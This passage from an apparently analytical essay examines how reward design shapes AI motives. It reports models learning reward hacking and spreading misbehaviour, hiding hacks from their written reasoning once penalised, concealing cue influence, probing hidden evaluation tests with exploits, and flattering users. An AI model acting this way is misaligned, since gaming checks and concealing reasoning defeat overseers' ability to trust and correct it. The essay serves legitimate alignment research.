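| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The colleague test alone accounts for more than four fifths of the highest average. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its control, but the evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its control also came to misbehave more. In another version of the experiment, which combined documents with hints in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b learned to hack and became significantly less misaligned.

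The documents may also have contributed. They increased misbehaviour in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect. A model trained on thousands of documents about reward hacking may learn to associate it with other bad behaviour, and rewarding the hack could then strengthen that behaviour too. If so, how far misbehaviour spreads depends on both the reward and what the model already associates with cheating.

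Golechha and colleagues also compared training with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a large penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to hack, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, it discussed the hack more openly, yet misbehaved more on the other tests. The researchers suspect that a model that doesn't reason about a hack may have memorised it.

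### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google had a related problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any of Google's products. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

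- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Hacking vocabulary fell much more than that, which suggests that the model also used fewer words to discuss the hacks it still mentioned.

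In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

A model could produce this result without wanting to deceive anyone. Suppose an undetected hack earns 1, a hack that the model mentions earns 0.4 after the penalty, and an honest failure earns 0. The update rule then favours silent hacks over open ones, whether or not the model understands why. A model that wants high reward would learn to keep quiet, but so would one that hacks out of habit and happens not to mention it on some attempts.

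The change does make motives harder to study. A reader who relied on the model's reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest, while its solutions suggested the opposite. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues' method has an advantage here because it measures what a model does after its beliefs change and doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

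### Comparing different forms of reward

*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) comes closer to comparing learned and verifiable rewards. Chua and Evans added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a cue changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied mainly on automatic checks of final answers, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, did so in 7%.

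Chua and Evans suggest that reward models encourage concealment. A reward model that scores the whole response may give a smooth argument a higher score than an admission that the answer came from a professor, whereas a check of the final answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it. They asked GPT-4o to act as a reward model and score both kinds of response, and its scores strongly favored those that hid the cue.

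This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge. R1 and V3 differ in much more than their rewards, and R1's final stage of training also used reward models. GPT-4o stood in for the actual reward models, and nobody trained a model on its scores. The test also measures whether a model discloses an influence on its answer, not what the model is trying to achieve.

None of the experiments described here trained copies of one model on the same tasks with sparse, dense, learned and verifiable rewards, and then tested their motives. Langosco and colleagues changed the levels and Anthropic's researchers changed the instructions, but both kept the reward fixed. Golechha and colleagues did change the reward by disabling the hacks, but they compared a flawed check with a better one, and both checks graded only the final program. Højmark and colleagues followed a single run over time. These experiments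 therefore don't directly support a claim that, say, verifiable rewards produce more reward-seeking than reward models do.

The missing experiment could train several copies of one language model on the same programming tasks. Some copies would earn a reward only for passing every test, others would earn a fraction for each test passed, and the rest would train on a reward model's prediction of the result. The researchers could then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to each copy. They would need several runs with each kind of reward, and sound tests, or they might only measure which reward was easiest to exploit. They would also have to compare copies with equal skill at the tasks as well as copies with equal training time, because a dense reward may just teach the same motive faster.

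A first experiment in CoinRun would be much cheaper. Researchers could reward one group of agents only for reaching the coin, and give a second group the same reward plus a potential-based bonus for moving right. If the second group ran past the coin more often when it was moved, the researchers would have shown that shaping can change what an agent aims at even when it doesn't change the best policy.

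## Whether a motive can be defined without naming a particular reward

A potential-based bonus for moving right would change the numbers a CoinRun agent receives, but not which policy is best. If a "reward-seeker" is an agent that wants the number it was trained on, the bonus also changes what a reward-seeker wants, even though the engineer added it only to speed up learning.

Of Wiewiora's two learners, only the first received shaping rewards, but both behave the same way, so their behavior can't be evidence that the first wants those rewards. A useful definition of a motive should assign both learners the same motives.

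In general, we can't set aside the reward that the engineers used and work out from an agent's behaviour which reward it pursues, because many rewards can fit the same behaviour and some behaviour fits no reward.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards have the same best policies in a given environment. (Skalse also led the work on hackable proxies.) To construct such a reward, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s, with 0 for states where the episode ends. Give each of the best actions a reward r such that

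r + γΨ(s′) = Ψ(s),

where s′ is the next state, and give every other action any reward that makes the left side smaller. If an action can lead to several states, use the average of the left side.

Suppose an agent in a corridor can stand still or step towards the exit, and γ is 0.9. Setting Ψ to −3 two steps from the exit and 7 one step from it allows the odd reward below.

| Position and action | Simple reward | Odd reward |
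|---|---|---|
| Two steps away, steps forward | 0 | −9.3 |
| Two steps away, stands still | 0 | −1 |
| One step away, steps into the exit | 1 | 7 |
| One step away, stands still | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under either reward is to walk straight out. With the odd reward, an agent two steps from the exit gets −9.3 + 0.9 × 7 = −3 for leaving, and −10 for standing still for ever. Skalse and colleagues point out that an engineer who only wants the best policy doesn't need to know which reward is the true one. But the two rewards may favour different choices elsewhere, so the difference matters to somebody interested in the agent's motive.

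Imperfect behaviour can reveal more about an agent's reward than perfect behaviour. If an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a known formula, the frequency of each mistake shows how serious it is. But the behaviour still can't reveal whether the reward includes potential-based shaping, or how the reward is divided among the possible results of an action. Suppose a machine drops a red or a blue ball with equal probability, and using it is worth 0.5 to the agent on average. The agent might value red balls at 1 and blue ones at 0, or the other way round, and watching it use this machine wouldn't show which.

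Now suppose somebody adjusts the machine to drop red balls 90% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards that agree in training can disagree by any amount after a change like this. For example, a reward of −125.125 for a red ball and 126.125 for a blue one averages 0.5 on the original machine and −100 on the adjusted one.

Human comparisons don't fully determine a reward function either. Even unlimited comparisons between complete episodes, from people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, can't rule out every form of potential-based shaping. They also can't determine the reward for events that never happen in the training environment. Two companies could therefore collect identical judgements and train their agents on different reward functions.

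### Behaviour that fits no reward

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer who must find a Markov reward that will get a learning agent to do a particular task. The designer might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible courses of events. The researchers prove that each of these three kinds includes some tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

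One of their examples works like this. A robot moves back and forth between two corridors, and must keep left in both or right in both. Let a and b be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and c and d the rewards for left and right in the second. Without discounting, each round trip earns:

- left in both: a + c
- right in both: b + d
- left, then right: a + d
- right, then left: b + c

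The two consistent policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two inconsistent ones. The consistent policies therefore can't both earn more than each inconsistent one. This remains true with discounting, which shrinks c and d by the same factor.

If the robot's state included the side it used last, the designer could express this task with a reward of 1 point for staying on that side. Whether a suitable reward exists therefore depends on how the designer describes the state. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find a reward for a given task and environment, or establish that none exists. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

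"Keep to one side" is a clear aim for a robot, but no reward based only on its current corridor and side captures it, because the correct side depends on which side the robot used before. Anyone who defines motives as rewards would have to either say that the robot has no motive or redescribe its world until a reward fits.

### Four definitions

Another approach is to define a motive by what the agent would choose when different aims conflict. The following definitions depend on the training reward to different degrees:

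- *Literal reward-seeking*: the agent chooses actions because it expects them to increase the number that its training used.
- *Turner's test*: the agent gets a lot of reward, and it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.
- *Fitness-seeking*: the agent aims, for its own sake, at having influence in deployment, or at something that closely causes such influence.
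- *Target states*: the agent's motive is the kind of state that it would bring about across a stated range of situations.

Literal reward-seeking is an ambiguous motive, because training uses several numbers that could count as the reward. Group relative policy optimisation, for example, turns each answer's raw reward into an advantage over the other answers in its group. An agent that wants raw reward has no reason to care whether the other attempts succeed, but one that wants a high advantage would gain by sabotaging them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from January 2026, lists this competitive motive as a possible result of training.

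The definition also has to state whether the agent wants reward beyond the current episode. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), people usually call an AI a reward-seeker if it wants reward in the current episode, but an AI could also want reward for every model that shares its weights. Only the second kind would give up reward now so that later copies could get more.

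An agent might care only about the return that follows its current action. With a single reward at the end of an episode and no discounting, this return equals the episode's reward. But if the agent receives rewards at several steps, Redwood Research considers "reward on the episode" ill-defined. So if an engineer adds a shaping reward, this version of the definition may be unusable without a rule for combining the rewards.

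Turner's test doesn't require an agent to represent reward. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, so in that game it chose reward without completing the task. Højmark and colleagues don't count it as a reward-seeker, because they require a model to represent its grader and act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the designers stopped giving points for the targets, the boat would presumably keep hitting them until further training changed its habits. Whether it passes Turner's test therefore depends on whether the choices it is given include a change in what earns reward.

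Language models can be given Turner's choice more directly. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, the user asks for an odd number, but a note attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. In a transcript they chose as an illustration, a late checkpoint of o3 chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. If the model does this reliably, its behavior fits the wording of Turner's 2022 test. It doesn't fit the narrower sense in Turner's later reply, which requires an attempt to influence the reward signal itself.

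The definition of fitness-seeking depends on what "closely causes" means. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris call a cause close if it explains much of the variation in which motives gain influence, through a mechanism with few steps. Reward is close in ordinary reinforcement learning. A habit of hard-coding answers to faulty tests is too many steps away to count. The definition doesn't require reward in particular, so it would also apply if developers kept the models they liked.

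Defining an aim by its target states separates what an agent pursues from the *success metric*, the score that shaped its aims. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the right. A target state can also involve the grader. If an agent would rather have a false report of success than succeed, the report is its target. This definition can therefore identify a reward-seeker without assuming that every agent trained on reward is one.

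### Five test cases

The table shows what would count as each motive in five cases. The last column lists some possible target states.

| Case | Literal reward-seeking | Turner's test | Fitness-seeking | Target states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game with a reward only for winning | Wants the 1 that follows a win | Prefers a false record of a win to an unrecorded win | Wants the recorded result, or to be kept | A win, or a record of one |
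| The same game with potential-based shaping | Wants the win reward plus the shaping rewards | The same choice, if whole-game totals count | The same | The same |
| A learned reward model | Wants a high score | Prefers a bad answer with a high score to a good one with a low score | Wants a high score, or to be kept | A user who is helped, a user who is pleased, or a high score |
| Hidden unit tests | Wants the reward for passing | Prefers a broken program that passes to a working one that fails | Wants the reward, or to be kept | Working software, or passed tests |
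| Training has ended | Has no training reward left to want | Needs a hypothetical reward | Wants to stay in use, or acts as if still in training | The same as before |

We can test whether a classification depends on the form of the reward by keeping the agent fixed and changing only the reward. Suppose a Go program prefers holding a commanding position to winning. Given a choice between a commanding position in a game that stops unfinished and a win that nobody records, it takes the position. If the engineers rewarded only winning, this choice earns nothing, so it isn't evidence of reward optimisation. But if they had given 0.01 points for each move it held a commanding position, the same choice would count as taking reward without completing the task.

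Potential-based shaping doesn't have this effect if the potential is zero in every position where the game ends and the test uses undiscounted totals. The program then loses at the end any reward it gained from its position. Turner's test can still give a different answer if "reward" means the reward for the next move, which shaping changes.

The label "fitness-seeking" applies consistently across rewards to an agent that wants influence itself, but less consistently to one that wants something close to influence. Suppose a coding agent wants its programs to pass tests. If its reward is the share of tests passed, passing tests explains all the variance in reward. If the engineers add an independent reward-model score with three times the standard deviation, passing tests explains 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the variance. The agent hasn't changed, but its aim is now much further from what training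 selects for. Mallen and Shlegeris describe passing tests as slightly further from selection than reward is, and they don't specify how close an aim must be to count as fitness-seeking.

Of the four definitions, only the one based on target states always gives the same answer when an engineer changes the reward but the agent stays the same. A different reward may still produce a different agent with other target states. The definition based on literal reward-seeking is the most sensitive to changes in the reward, because any change to the reward formula changes what the agent would have to want.

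A real case with hidden tests shows another weakness of the literal definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Presumably no training reward depended on the result, so the model was a literal reward-seeker only if it believed that one did. Fitness-seeking describes the case more naturally, because evaluations can influence which models a company releases. Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem by also counting a grader in an evaluation, or a monitor in deployment, as a source of "reward".

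### When training has ended

It is unclear what a literal reward-seeker would do once nobody is updating or grading it. Højmark and colleagues describe the grader's approval as undefined in that case. An agent that wanted approval only to protect some other goal would have no reason to please graders that no longer affect that goal.

Redwood Research identifies two ways an agent that wanted reward for its own sake might behave. It could always act on the possibility that it is still in training, however unlikely that seems, or it could give its wish for reward less weight as training becomes less likely. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that a conversation is part of training. Its wish for reward favours flattery with a strength of 10, and its other motives favour honesty with a strength of 1. If the agent multiplies the strength of its wish for reward by 5%, the result is 0.5,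 which is less than 1, so it is honest. If it always acts as though it is in training, it flatters the user.

The two agents would behave identically while they were certain they were in training. Training could favour the one that always assumes it is in training, because the other might relax after wrongly concluding that it had been deployed. But this pressure would be weak if training rarely gave either agent much reason to think it had been deployed.

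The end of training doesn't always remove the reward. The network in gwern's lever example kept following reward after its weights had stopped changing, because it still received rewards as an input. In other systems, training never ends. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that if an AI keeps learning in deployment, anyone predicting its motives has to specify the moment the prediction is for. This also applies to target states, which continued learning can change.

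### Whether a broad definition predicts anything

A definition of motive that leaves out the reward may be so broad that it fits every agent. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge in a footnote that their notion of a motive can describe any AI, because one can always give the AI a separate motive for each situation, to do whatever it does there. A robot stuck in a corner would then want to be in the corner. Mallen and Shlegeris regard this flexibility as useful because it lets them treat fixed habits and long-term goals within one framework.

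A motive proposed in advance can predict an agent's choices. Suppose an agent faces 20 new choices with two options each, and the proposed motive favours one option each time. An agent choosing at random would match all 20 predictions about once in a million attempts, so a perfect match is strong evidence that the choices were not random. Motives invented separately after each choice predict nothing, because they could be made to fit any behaviour.

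Such predictions matter most in situations unlike training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* contrasts two AIs that both exploit faulty tests. One has a coherent wish for reward, so a more capable version might find creative ways to get it. The other has a collection of habits that suited its training and is unlikely to pursue new strategies competently. The essay compares this to how people differ in status-seeking and curiosity. Evolution selected for both traits in some of our ancestors, and they lead people to quite different lives today.

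Predicting choices from motives also requires assumptions about beliefs. Suppose an honest agent loses reward because it won't hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Further training might lead it to hard-code the answer, either by making it want to pass tests or by making it believe that the developers want hard-coding. Mallen and Shlegeris note that the two resulting agents would behave differently if the developers convinced them that hard-coding was unwelcome. Without checking this, an observer could easily mistake a false belief for a bad motive.

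### Whether the designer's intention comes back in

Any definition based on an agent's choices needs a set of situations in which to observe them, and somebody has to pick those situations. Researchers moved the coin in CoinRun because the designers had intended the agent to want it, but they could have changed the colour of the walls instead. The selection of situations matters because, as the proof about changed environments shows, rewards that agree throughout training can imply almost any behaviour outside it.

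This objection is strongest against Turner's test, which needs a "task" that is separate from the reward. Suppose one of a program's hidden tests accepts only a wrong answer, and an agent adds special code to pass it. If the task was to write correct software, the agent chose reward over the task, but if the customer's contract defines the task as passing every test, the agent did the task. The agent and the reward are the same in both cases, so the classification depends entirely on what somebody intended.

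Defining a motive by its target state depends less on what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents went to a yellow gem rather than a red line, which shows a preference for colour over shape. The designers' intentions may explain why the researchers offered that choice, and we need to know them to call the preference a mistake, but they don't affect which object the agents chose.

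The description still covers only the alternatives that the researchers thought to test. Højmark and colleagues explicitly accept this limit, and treat reward-seeking as something a model does to some degree on a stated range of inputs. A model that followed the grader over every alternative they tested might still give more weight to an authority they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave.
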